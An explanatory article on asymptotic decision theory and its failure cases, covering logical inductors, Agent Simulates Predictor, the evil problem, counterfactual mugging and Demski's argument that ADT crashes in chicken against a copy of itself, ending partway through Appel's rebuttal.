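# Where asymptotic decision theory goes wrong: Abram Demski's failure cases

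## Why predictors are hard for an agent that learns about itself

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a 2016 proposal for how a computer program should choose between actions when it is uncertain about mathematical facts, including its own output. Its main attraction is that it solves Agent Simulates Predictor, a puzzle on which an earlier, related theory loses nearly a million dollars a round. In a short 2017 post, "Where does ADT Go Wrong?", Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an ADT agent crashes when it plays chicken against a copy of itself. In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each would rather the other swerved. Demski blamed the way ADT learns what would have happened if it had acted differently. A 2018 write-up disputed his argument. The dispute is about details of ADT that make little sense unless the reader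 knows the earlier theory and the puzzle it fails on.

### Newcomb's problem and a program's other options

Most decision theories tell an agent to take the action with the highest expected payoff, but they disagree about how to calculate that payoff. Newcomb's problem exposes this disagreement. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Nozick presented the puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had formulated it.

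Evidential decision theory scores an action by the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth $950,000 on average and taking both is worth $51,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the usual formal version, in which the agent draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links that lead into its own action, sets the action directly and traces what changes. The contents of the opaque box do not change, and whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes both and usually finds the opaque box empty.

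The same split appears without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability *p* to the other program cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting, and so defects. But because the programs are identical, their outputs must match, and a causal graph doesn't represent that logical link.

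Evidential reasoning does account for the link, but it can't evaluate actions that the agent is certain it won't take. The probability of a state S given an act A is P(S & A)/P(A), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard condition that P(A) must not be zero. An agent that can work out from its own source code what it will do gives every other action probability zero, so it would have to divide by zero to evaluate those actions.

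Such an agent needs logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not in fact give. These are awkward because the supposition contradicts a mathematical fact, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. People still reason sensibly about impossible suppositions. In an example from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might answer that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Turning this ability into a rule that a program could follow is an unsolved problem.

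### A market in mathematical sentences

A real agent partly escapes this problem because it usually does not know its output until it has finished computing. Until then it has what Garrabrant and colleagues call logical uncertainty, which more thinking can settle. They distinguish this from empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a coin toss, which only observation can settle. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, for example, is logically uncertain about whether it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt about a true claim: 1 + 1 = 2 implies the claim, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

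Their remedy, the logical inductor, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them daily. It works like a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price each day is the algorithm's probability for that sentence. A slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems, which reveal what some of the shares are worth. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can earn unbounded profit from its prices while risking only a bounded amount.

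Suppose the market kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger *n*. A trader could sell one share each day, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and make an average of about 20 cents a share for as long as the mispricing lasted. The condition rules that out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents, long before anyone computes the digits. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and that its bounds on the speed of learning are poor.

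The sentences on the market can be about programs, including the agent's own. Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) uses this directly. The agent faces a long sequence of similar problems, with more computing time on each, and learns its payoff after every round. On round *n* it uses the inductor to estimate the expected payoff conditional on each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This is evidential decision theory with market prices as beliefs. LIDT also has the agent explore at random on rare occasions, because of a problem that looks trivial.

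### The action never taken

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed that an agent that simply compares conditional expectations can take the $5 forever. He scaled the payoff so that the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. Suppose also that one trader begins with most of the market's wealth and uses it to hold the expected payoff at about 0.5 given that the agent takes the $5, and at about 0 given that it takes the $10. The agent then takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was accurate, and its absurd bet about the $10 is void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader therefore keeps its money and does the same the next day.

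The agent can't correct the error from experience, because it would have to observe the payoff from an action it never takes. Garrabrant calls this first obstacle "Untaken actions are not observable."

Agents that reason by proof instead of by probability have a version of the same trouble. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider a program that searches for proofs about what taking each bill would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 is better, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "taking the $5 brings $5, and taking the $10 brings $0". If the program proved P, it would take the $5. The second half of P would then be true, because the program wouldn't take the $10 and a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and by Löb's theorem it follows that P has a proof. Given enough time to search, the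 program finds that proof and takes the $5.

The importance of the rich trader is open to question. A commenter on Garrabrant's post said the toy problem has an easier solution: an inductor that respects simple logical relations and gives probability 1 to anything that has a proof will get it right, because the link between bill and payoff is trivial to prove. But the toy problem stands in for harder cases, where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

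A little uncertainty about one's own action does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it should expect to be malfunctioning, so it concludes that going right is terrible and keeps going left. The conditional probability is defined, but it describes what happens when a broken agent goes right, so the agent can't use it to predict what would happen if it went right while working properly.

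To fix this, the agent must explore by taking every action occasionally. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the rest. Garrabrant's version sets a small threshold ε and has the agent take an action whenever the inductor's probability that it will do so falls below ε. If that probability stayed below ε, the agent would take the action every round, and traders betting on it would get rich. If it stayed well above ε while the agent preferred something else, the agent would never take the action, and traders betting against it would get rich. The probability therefore stays close to ε, the agent takes the action in about a fraction ε of rounds, and no efficient trader can predict which ones. Under this rule, the agent learns to take the $10 except when it is exploring.

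Exploration means the agent occasionally makes a deliberate mistake, which could be disastrous if one of the available actions is. Garrabrant thought another flaw was worse. The agent can now take an action either because it looked best or because the exploration rule fired, and actions taken for one reason may be more predictable than actions taken for the other. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a candidate for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A theft that comes from a rare and unforeseeable exploration step might well benefit the candidate, since the interviewer would neither expect it nor hold it against an otherwise honest guard. But the interviewer would reject a candidate with a settled disposition to steal. The agent learns about theft from exploration steps and applies what it learns to deciding whether to steal deliberately.

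(Garrabrant's second obstacle is that a logical inductor gives an agent no way to be updateless about computations, that is, to follow the policy that would have looked best before it worked out some mathematical fact.)

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), the flaw in exploration causes a steady loss. Gary Drescher proposed the problem in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) brought it from a small mailing list to a wider audience. In a comment there, Drescher gave part of the credit to Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed prisoner's dilemmas with the same difficulty. ASP is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. In the original version, the agent can learn the prediction by simulating the predictor. It then treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both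 boxes. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can follow that short piece of reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A weaker agent that could not run the simulation might have won the million.

The outcome depends on the axioms that the agent and predictor use, as well as on computing power. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two cases with agents that search for proofs, using Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and the much stronger axioms of set theory. In the first case, the agent uses set theory and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that the prediction will match its choice, so it takes one box and finds it full. When the two systems are swapped, the agent can no longer prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, so it takes both boxes, as the predictor foresees.

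For agents that learn, the problem takes a repeated form. On each round the agent picks action 1, which corresponds to taking one box, or action 2, which corresponds to taking both. With *q* for the predictor's probability that the agent will take action 1, the payoff is

$1,000,000 × *q*, plus $1,000 if the agent takes action 2.

Replacing the all-or-nothing box in Newcomb's paradox with a probability loses little of the puzzle. Scott Aaronson observed in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that the paradox needs only a predictor that can calculate how likely each choice is.

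Suppose LIDT plays this game, exploring once in 100,000 rounds, and starts well by taking action 1 on all the other rounds. The predictor learns the pattern and sets *q* at 0.99999, so an ordinary round pays $999,990. When the agent explores, it takes action 2, which the predictor cannot foresee, so *q* is still 0.99999 and the round pays $1,000,990. The same happens every time the agent explores. The inductor therefore learns, correctly, that rounds with action 2 pay $1,000 more than rounds with action 1. LIDT takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, so it begins to choose action 2.

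As the agent takes action 2 more often, the predictor lowers *q*, and the payoff falls with it. The agent still favors action 2, because within any stretch of play the forecast is about the same whichever action it takes, so action 2 keeps its $1,000 lead. In the end the agent takes action 2 on all but one round in 100,000, *q* is 0.00001, and an ordinary round pays $1,010. When the agent occasionally explores action 1, it receives $10 and has fresh evidence that action 2 is the better choice.

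Garrabrant had shown the same drift in a version of the five-and-ten problem where the agent gets a large bonus for being likely, by the inductor's estimate, to take the $5. The agent settles on the $10 and forgoes the bonus. LIDT has this difficulty with weak predictors. Garrabrant also noted that a much stronger predictor that can foresee the exploration rounds removes it, because exploring an action then brings the reward or penalty for being predicted to take it.

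A contributor to the discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* objected that the game is unfair because the outcome depends on how complex the agent's algorithm is, when it should depend only on what the agent chooses. The best answer in that discussion is that if the predictor is itself a logical inductor with access to the results of earlier rounds, it will eventually learn any consistent policy, whatever the agent's source code. An agent that always took action 1 would then collect close to $1,000,000 a round. On that reading, the game rewards only the agent's policy, so unfairness doesn't explain LIDT's failure.

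LIDT's estimates are also accurate, since action 2 really does earn an extra $1,000 on the rounds where LIDT explores. But the agent has to choose which action to take routinely, and its history contains no clean comparison between those policies. Someone outside the game can easily make the comparison by replacing the agent with different simple programs and looking at the payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this outside view assumes most of what needs explaining, because it already divides the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes. The agent never observes how payoffs depend on which program fills the hole. ADT tries to give the agent this function from programs to payoffs, so that it can compare strategies such as "always take action 1" without having to try them by chance. The remaining question is where an agent should get its counterfactuals, if not from its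 own history.

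## Choosing a strategy when the counterfactual is given

ADT has two parts. DDT picks a function that fixes what each program would earn, and SADT uses that function to choose among the programs. SADT doesn't have to learn counterfactuals, so if it fails when given the right function, the problem is how it chooses.

Jack Gallagher posted the paper introducing ADT on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research forum on 15 October 2016. The fullest later account is *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which Alex Appel published in September 2018 under the name Diffractor. Appel changed several definitions, and some failures below affect only one of the two versions.

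### Copying the best strategy

A strategy is a program that produces a move on every round, such as "always take action 1". SADT has a finite list of strategies. An embedder is a function that takes a strategy's move and returns the payoff that move would bring. It represents the game as seen from outside, with the agent's move as the input.

On round *t*, SADT copies the strategy *a* with the highest value of

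𝔼ₜ[*E*ₜ(*a*ₜ)].

Here *a*ₜ is the strategy's move on that round, *E*ₜ(*a*ₜ) is the payoff the embedder returns for it, and the outer 𝔼ₜ is the logical inductor's expectation of that payoff. SADT needs the inductor because the embedder may be very slow to compute, for example if it contains a predictor or another agent that runs long calculations. The inductor can make a decent guess at the result before the computation finishes. In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, Demski describes the procedure as imitating whichever agent does best on the problem.

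SADT doesn't need to explore. LIDT could go wrong in the five-and-ten problem because a bet about the $10 was void whenever the agent took the $5. But the embedder's output for "always take the $10" is a calculation with a definite answer, whatever SADT does, so a rich trader who bets that the answer is 0 will eventually lose the money. The price will then move to the right value.

The same feature solves Agent Simulates Predictor. The payoff there depends mainly on *q*, the predictor's probability that the agent takes action 1. The right embedder puts the strategy into the whole game, so the predictor forecasts that strategy instead of SADT. If the strategy is "always take action 1", the predictor learns the pattern, *q* approaches 1 and the payoff approaches $1,000,000. If it is "always take action 2", *q* approaches 0 and the payoff approaches $1,000. SADT therefore copies "always take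 action 1". The inductor learns that SADT keeps taking action 1, so the forecast for SADT itself also approaches 1, and SADT's actual payoff approaches $1,000,000.

This depends on having the right embedder. If the embedder changed only the agent's move and left *q* at whatever the predictor currently expected of SADT, action 2 would appear to earn $1,000 more on every round, and SADT would end up with the same bad result as LIDT. Demski notes that LIDT's reasoning is in a sense more realistic, since action 2 does bring more money on any particular round. SADT does better because it expects to get the reward other agents get if it switches to their strategies.

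Appel was about 90% confident that ADT also wins on two related puzzles. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveler only after predicting that the traveler will pay once they reach town. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends a demand for money that is evidence of a disaster only if the recipient would refuse to pay.

### The theorem and the matching game

The 2016 paper offered examples and a theorem meant to show that, in the long run, SADT does at least as well as every strategy on its list. Appel puts this in terms of regret, the total amount more that a listed strategy would have earned than SADT. Regret divided by the number of rounds should not stay above zero as the rounds go on.

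The theorem required strong conditions. Every strategy on the list had to converge, so that its probabilities over moves settled down. The embedders had to be continuous, so that strategies whose moves became nearly identical earned nearly identical payoffs. Given a convergent strategy, an embedder also had to return a payoff that settled on a single value. Finally, SADT had to use a softened version of maximization, which spreads probability over strategies with nearly equal scores so that its choice changes smoothly. Strict maximization jumps from one strategy to another when a tiny change reverses their order.

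Few games meet all of these conditions. Appel points out that even "predict this sequence of bits" does not. Unless the sequence eventually stops changing, a good guesser has to keep changing its answer, so it never converges.

The theorem also turned out to be false. Its proof groups the strategies that tie for the highest payoff in the limit, and correctly shows that SADT ends up putting all its probability on that group. The error is in the next step, which infers that SADT's behavior must approach that of a single strategy in the group. Two strategies can earn the same amount by doing different things, and a mixture of them may earn something else.

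A simple matching game shows that SADT can do worse than either of the strategies it chooses between. The agent and an opponent each pick left or right, and the agent earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The opponent always uses the same probabilities as the agent. If "always left" goes into the embedder, both players go left and the agent earns 1. "Always right" also earns 1. Since the two strategies tie, the softened rule gives each probability one half. SADT and the opponent then each go left half the time, but they draw separately, so they match with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

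SADT thus earns half of what either of its own strategies earns, in an ordinary game with no hostile predictor. The game also seems to meet the theorem's conditions. Both strategies are constant, and if the agent goes left with probability *x*, the payoff is *x*² + (1 − *x*)², which is continuous. Making the rule less soft doesn't help, because the strategies are exactly tied and the agent still chooses each half the time. An agent that picked one and stuck with it would earn 1, but the theorem's smooth rule doesn't allow that.

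One commenter on Appel's write-up first welcomed the correction as a sign that researchers in the area had not been checking their arguments rigorously enough. The commenter then suspected that the proof might be valid after all, but after seeing the faulty step agreed that it was an error.

### The evil problem

Appel's version of SADT picks the highest-scoring strategy instead of using the softened rule. This makes it vulnerable to a different game, which Appel calls the evil problem and credits to the forum user drnickbone.

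An agent chooses one of two boxes. A highly accurate predictor predicts which box SADT would take, leaves that box empty and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is shiny, and the agent values its looks at $10. An SADT agent will find no money whichever box it takes. Any other agent that can work out SADT's choice can take the other box and get the $1,000.

Played repeatedly, the game never lets SADT settle. Let *p* be the inductor's probability that SADT takes the shiny box. The predictor fills the plain box whenever SADT takes the shiny one, so the embedder's expected payoffs are

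- $1,000 × *p* for "always take the plain box"
- $1,000 × (1 − *p*) + $10 for "always take the shiny box".

If *p* is high, the plain box looks better and SADT starts taking it, which brings *p* down. If *p* is low, the shiny box looks better and *p* goes back up. The two payoffs are equal at *p* = 0.505, where each strategy is worth $505 a round. SADT hovers there, taking the shiny box 50.5% of the time in a pattern that the inductor can't predict. It never finds the $1,000, so its own average is 0.505 × $10, or $5.05. (Appel gives 50.25%, $502.50 and $5.025, but those numbers don't balance the stated payoffs.)

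SADT's estimates are accurate here, as LIDT's were in Agent Simulates Predictor. The box SADT left behind contained $1,000 every time, which anyone can check afterwards, and a program that always took the plain box would average $505. But SADT doesn't get that payoff by copying that program's move, because the predictor is still responding to SADT. Appel argues that every decision theory that treats the environment as a function and plugs actions into it can fail in the same way.

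It is less clear that the evil problem counts against the 2016 paper. The commenter who had taken a second look at the proof also objected that nobody can build the game for the original ADT. The original theorem concerns the limit of the agent's behavior as an accuracy parameter shrinks to zero, and that limit may not be computable. An embedder has to be computable, so it can't contain a predictor that runs the limiting agent. Appel agreed that the game fails against the original, but attributed this to the 2016 agents being allowed to output probabilities over moves. Appel had removed that option because it assumes perfect randomization, and preferred to model randomness as a device in the environment that the agent can consult and that may be correlated with other things. The commenter replied that the limit blocks the construction with or without randomization. On either account, the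 original theorem fails because of the matching game, and the evil problem is a fault in the later version.

### What counts as a fair game

No decision theory can win every game, since someone can always write a game that punishes agents for using that theory. An optimality theorem therefore has to be about fair games. In the 2016 paper, a game is fair if all agents that take the same action get the same result. The evil problem is fair by this definition, because anyone who takes the plain box on a given round gets whatever is in it, however they decided. But the problem is plainly rigged against SADT, and it could be rigged the same way against any other theory, so the old definition includes games that no theory could be expected to win.

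Appel proposed a stricter condition, that the embedder be "regret-free". An embedder *E* is regret-free if an SADT agent that optimizes for *E* does at least as well in *E*, in the long run, as one that optimizes for any other embedder. The agent then never has reason to wish it had been wrong about which game it was in.

The evil problem fails this condition. An SADT agent that falsely believed only the plain box ever pays would take the plain box every round and average $505, while the correctly informed agent averages $5.05. If the predictor instead forecasts whoever is actually choosing, everyone finds an empty box, the best anyone can do is take the shiny one for $10, and there is nothing to regret. Appel argues that this second game is the proper way to compare decision theories on the evil problem because it treats them all alike.

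The condition also restores a version of the lost theorem. For any strategy on the list, some *F* rewards exactly that strategy on every round, and an agent that optimizes for this *F* behaves just as the strategy does. In a regret-free game, SADT must therefore do at least as well as each of its strategies, by the inductor's estimates. This result is weaker than it sounds because the definition nearly assumes it, since a game counts as regret-free only if SADT does well in it.

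Appel also admitted that because the definition mentions only SADT, a game that systematically punishes some other decision theory can still count as fair. One could instead define fairness relative to each agent, but then an ordinary game can count as unfair to a simple agent just because the agent isn't clever enough to play it well.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the matching game and the evil problem, SADT earns less than a strategy on its own list would. Counterfactual mugging is harder to judge, because it isn't obvious that the agent should want to do what SADT fails to do. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009. The original uses a coin toss, but the version used here relies on a digit of π.

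A reliable predictor looks at a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Suppose the game repeats with a new digit each time. About half the digits are odd, so an agent that always pays when asked averages about ($10,000 − $100)/2 = $4,950 a round, while an agent that always refuses gets nothing.

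SADT refuses to pay. When the predictor asks for money, the digit is already known to be even, so the inductor estimates this round's payoff at −$100 for "always pay" and $0 for "never pay", and SADT copies "never pay". The agent could get the $10,000 only if the digit were odd, which is now known to be mathematically impossible. Even if the 2016 theorem had been true, it wouldn't have covered this game, because the payoff to "always pay" swings between −$100 and $10,000 and never converges.

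So SADT handles Agent Simulates Predictor but not counterfactual mugging, although both seem to call for the policy that looked best in advance. Demski explains why in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that sticks to the better policy benefits in the situation it is actually in. He calls this "all-upside" updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays loses $100, and the gain goes to another possible version of the agent, which the one paying no longer believes in. Whether the trade is good depends on the probabilities the agent started with. Demski calls this "mixed-upside" updatelessness, and gives ADT as an example of a theory that achieves the all-upside kind but not the mixed-upside kind.

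A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both cases. Demski largely accepted this and restated the distinction, saying that in all-upside cases the agent's policy rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while in mixed-upside cases it takes a gamble. In another reply, a commenter argued more strongly against theories like ADT. If someone offers an agent the chance today to become the kind of agent that pays tomorrow, ordinary expected-value reasoning favors accepting. The commenter concluded that an AI that refuses to pay would rewrite itself, so there is little point in studying a theory that no agent would keep. Demski answered that full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with logical uncertainty, in which case some compromise is needed.

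An apparently easy repair is to have the agent choose which strategy to copy after only a little computation, before it has worked out the digit, and then use its full computing power to run that strategy. A commenter on Appel's write-up suggested this, but added that there is no standard way of deciding how little computation to use. If the agent thinks for too long, it learns the digit and refuses, but if it stops too early, the inductor's beliefs may be so poor that it picks a terrible strategy. Demski asks what should happen when the mugging depends on whether some large number is prime. Many quick tests give partial evidence, and nothing determines when the agent should stop applying them.

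Demski also designed a theory, called average decision theory, in which the agent pays without forgetting anything. He wanted to know whether solving the first of Garrabrant's two obstacles, the problem of untaken actions, would also solve the second, the lack of updatelessness. So he assumed correct logical counterfactuals, much as SADT assumes its embedder. The agent has a finite list of strategies. On each round, it works out what each strategy would have averaged over all the rounds so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another's average is better by more than a small margin ε.

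In counterfactual mugging, "always pay" has averaged about $4,950 and "never pay" has averaged $0, so the agent pays, even though it knows that today's digit is even. Demski proved that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best strategy on its list, as long as each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes fade. This is because once every running average has stopped moving by more than half of ε, no other strategy's average can exceed the current one's by enough to cause another switch. If the effects of a single early decision never fade, the guarantee fails, and the agent ignores those effects when it chooses.

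The larger difficulty is that the answer depends on which rounds go into the average. Suppose the sequence contains only the rounds with even digits. "Always pay" then loses $100 every time, and the same agent refuses, even though the request it faces hasn't changed. Demski compared the choice of sequence to the choice of starting probabilities in updateless decision theory, which also determines what possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggested using the broader sequence when in doubt, but didn't expect to find a universal one.

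Average decision theory also leaves open where its counterfactuals come from. Demski doubted that it could learn them the way ADT does, mainly because he didn't think that method worked well for ADT.

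## Learning the counterfactual, and the crash in chicken

SADT and average decision theory both start with the right counterfactuals, but a real agent has only its record of moves and payoffs. Many embedders can fit the same record, and DDT is the part of ADT that has to choose one.

### The reality filter and the optimistic choice

DDT has a finite list of embedders. It never sees the game from outside, but it learns its actual payoff, *U*ₜ, after each round. In the version that Appel sets out in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, every embedder has to get through a reality filter. An embedder *E* passes on round *t* if

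|𝔼ₜ[*E*ₜ(ADTₜ)] − 𝔼ₜ[*U*ₜ]| < δₜ.

Here 𝔼ₜ[*E*ₜ(ADTₜ)] is the inductor's estimate of what *E* returns for the ADT agent itself, and 𝔼ₜ[*U*ₜ] is its estimate of the payoff in the real game. The two estimates must agree to within a tolerance δₜ.

DDT then picks the embedder with the highest value of

*R*ₜ(*E*) × 𝔼ₜ[*E*ₜ(SADT(*E*)ₜ)].

The weight *R*ₜ(*E*) is close to 1 when *E* closely matches reality and 0 when *E* fails the filter. The other factor is the payoff that an SADT agent optimizing for *E* would get in *E*. DDT passes the chosen embedder to SADT, which copies the best strategy in it. This choice is optimistic because, of all the embedders that seem right about ADT's own payoff, DDT uses the one in which an agent could do best.

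This definition is circular because ADT's move depends on the inductor's predictions about ADT. The circularity is allowed, since a program can contain its own source code and the inductor only has to estimate what the program will do.

The tolerance δₜ starts loose, while the inductor's estimates are poor, and shrinks toward zero, so an embedder with even a small lasting error eventually fails. The embedder that describes the real game should survive. If its price for ADT's payoff stayed different from the price of the real payoff, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, because both are worth the same on average. But this shows only that the gap eventually closes. If δₜ shrinks faster than the gap, the true embedder fails too. In a follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), Appel could not guarantee any particular safe rate and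 said the safe rate might be uncomputably slow.

Optimism does the job that random exploration did for LIDT. Suppose the left box pays 0.5 and the right box pays 0.8, and DDT has three embedders:

- an accurate one
- a rosy one, in which the left box pays 1 and the right box 0.8
- a gloomy one, in which the left box pays 0.5 and the right box nothing.

DDT tries the rosy embedder, takes the left box and gets 0.5. The rosy embedder returns 1 for an agent that does this, so it fails the filter. The gloomy embedder still fits everything that has happened, but an agent can get only 0.5 in it, compared with 0.8 in the accurate one. DDT therefore switches to the accurate embedder and takes the right box. An LIDT agent that never explored could have kept the gloomy belief forever. DDT discovers its overestimates by acting on them, and an underestimate does no harm as long as a better embedder is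 on the list and passes the filter.

### Why the list has to be finite

The same optimism is disastrous when the list of embedders is infinite. Appel imagines a button. In the first embedder, every press gives a reward of 1. In the second, the first press gives an electric shock and all later presses give a reward of 1. In the third, the first two presses give shocks, and so on. Suppose the button always gives a shock. After 50 shocks, the agent has ruled out every embedder in which the shocks stop sooner, but the one in which they stop after 50 still fits. That embedder also offers the highest reward, so the agent presses again. The next shock rules it out, but the embedder in which the shocks stop after 51 still fits, so the agent keeps pressing.

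A finite list runs out of such embedders. A commenter suggested keeping the infinite list and penalizing the more complex embedders, as some algorithms do when choosing among infinitely many slot machines. If the penalty grew quickly enough, leaving the button alone would eventually look better than pressing it again. The penalty doesn't address another limitation Appel mentions, that ADT optimizes each choice separately and has no natural way to plan a sequence of them.

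### What the filter cannot see

Even with a short list, the filter checks only the payoff an embedder returns for ADT, so an embedder can be wrong about every other agent and still pass.

For example, suppose that in Agent Simulates Predictor the list contains the right embedder and a shortsighted one, which changes the agent's move but not the forecast *q*. Both return ADT's real payoff when ADT goes in, so both pass. When *q* is near 1, the shortsighted embedder gives almost $1,001,000 for action 2, and the right embedder gives $1,000,000 for action 1. DDT chooses the shortsighted one and takes action 2. That lowers *q*, and once *q* falls below 0.999 the right embedder looks better again. As a result, *q* stays near that point, and ADT takes action 2 about once in a thousand rounds, earning roughly $1,000 a round less than the maximum. ADT still does well compared with LIDT, which loses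 nearly everything in this game, but it never rejects the shortsighted embedder, however long it plays.

In chicken, Demski argued, an embedder of this kind ruins the agent.

### Chicken against a copy

Two identical ADT agents play chicken repeatedly. With Appel's payoffs, a player gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.8 for swerving, and 0 in a crash. If both always swerve, each gets 0.8 a round.

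From player 1's point of view, the difficulty is what player 2 would do if someone other than ADT were sitting in player 1's car. In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, Demski considers three answers:

- Copy puts the input agent in both cars.
- Spoofer puts the input agent in player 1's car. Player 2 is an ADT agent that believes, correctly, that it is playing against the input agent.
- Delusion also puts the input agent in player 1's car. Player 2 is an ADT agent that believes it is playing against ADT, whoever is really there.

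Demski didn't choose the name Delusion and would have called it "the real embedder". He kept the name because it is debatable which embedder represents the situation best.

On his account, the three give player 1 these payoffs:

| Embedder | "Always straight" | "Always swerve" | ADT itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0.8 | the real payoff |
| Spoofer | 1 | 0.8 | the real payoff |
| Delusion | 1 if ADT swerves, 0 if ADT goes straight | 0.8 | the real payoff |

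In Copy, a driver who always goes straight meets another driver who always goes straight, and they crash. In Spoofer, player 2 sees that its opponent will never swerve, learns that going straight means crashing, and swerves. In Delusion, player 2 ignores who its opponent is and does whatever ADT does against ADT.

When the input is ADT itself, all three reproduce the real game of ADT against ADT, so all three pass the reality filter. DDT then picks the most optimistic one, Spoofer, and SADT copies "always straight", expecting a payoff of 1. The real player 2 runs the same program and reaches the same conclusion, so both go straight and get 0. As Demski puts it, SADT "thinks that it moves first" against other SADT agents. Visibly throwing away the steering wheel would help a driver who did it before the other driver decided, but here both drivers act as if they had already done so.

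Spoofer is a reasonable hypothesis. If someone replaced player 1 with a program that could only go straight, and player 2 knew it, player 2 would swerve. The mistake is to infer that player 2 would also swerve if ADT imitated that program.

### Where to put the blame

Demski considers several explanations of the crash. The simplest is that the game doesn't meet the conditions of the 2016 optimality theorem. He accepts this but doesn't find it interesting, since it doesn't explain why SADT does badly when the conditions fail.

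A more worrying possibility is that SADT fails because it assumes it can get any agent's payoff by copying that agent's strategy. LIDT does not assume this, but it is harder to prove theorems about because it relies on the agent's own history. If this explanation were right, fixing the problem would probably remove ADT's main success, since the same assumption lets it win Agent Simulates Predictor.

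Demski doesn't think this is quite right either. SADT only uses the counterfactual it is given, and with Copy it would have swerved. So the embedder is wrong, and DDT is at fault for choosing it. He has some doubts about the optimism but mainly faults the filter, which checks that an embedder agrees with reality when the DDT agent is the input. He thinks the input for this check should be the strategy finally selected.

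This test rejects Spoofer. The strategy selected under Spoofer is "always straight", for which Spoofer returns 1, but an agent that follows this strategy against its copy gets 0. Demski also thinks this is the right reason to reject Spoofer, since the embedder returns a higher payoff than the agent can actually get.

A commenter on the post proposed a condition that combines the old test with the new one. If SADT picks strategy π in response to embedder *F*, then approximately

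𝔼[*F*(π)] = 𝔼[*F*(DDT)] = 𝔼[*U*].

The right-hand equality is the existing reality filter. The left-hand equality also requires *F* to give the agent and the strategy it copies the same payoff. For Spoofer in chicken, the three numbers are 1, 0 and 0. The commenter thought this condition was necessary for reasonable counterfactuals but not obviously sufficient.

Demski suspected that such a filter might turn ADT into something like LIDT, though he had not worked out much about it. The five-and-ten problem supports his suspicion. Suppose the agent has been taking the $5, worth 0.5, and has two embedders. For taking the $10, the accurate embedder gives 1 and the pessimistic one gives 0. Under the pessimistic embedder, SADT picks the $5, and all three numbers in the commenter's condition are 0.5, so that embedder passes. Under the accurate embedder, SADT picks the $10, which the embedder values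 at 1. But the agent is still taking the $5, so the other two numbers are 0.5 and the accurate embedder fails. The agent therefore keeps the pessimistic embedder and continues to take the $5.

This is the problem of untaken actions again, and the agent would need something like random exploration for the accurate embedder to have a chance of passing. The original filter doesn't need exploration because it feeds in ADT itself, so an accurate embedder passes whatever the agent does. But feeding in ADT itself also lets Spoofer through in chicken.

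### The dispute over Spoofer

Researchers set ADT aside for a while because they believed it crashed in chicken, but Appel argued that they were mistaken. Suppose ADT settled on going straight. It would crash every round and get 0, while Spoofer kept returning 1 for ADT. Spoofer would fail the reality filter, and ADT would stop using it. With player 2 going straight, Copy and Delusion both favor swerving, so ADT would swerve, contradicting the assumption.

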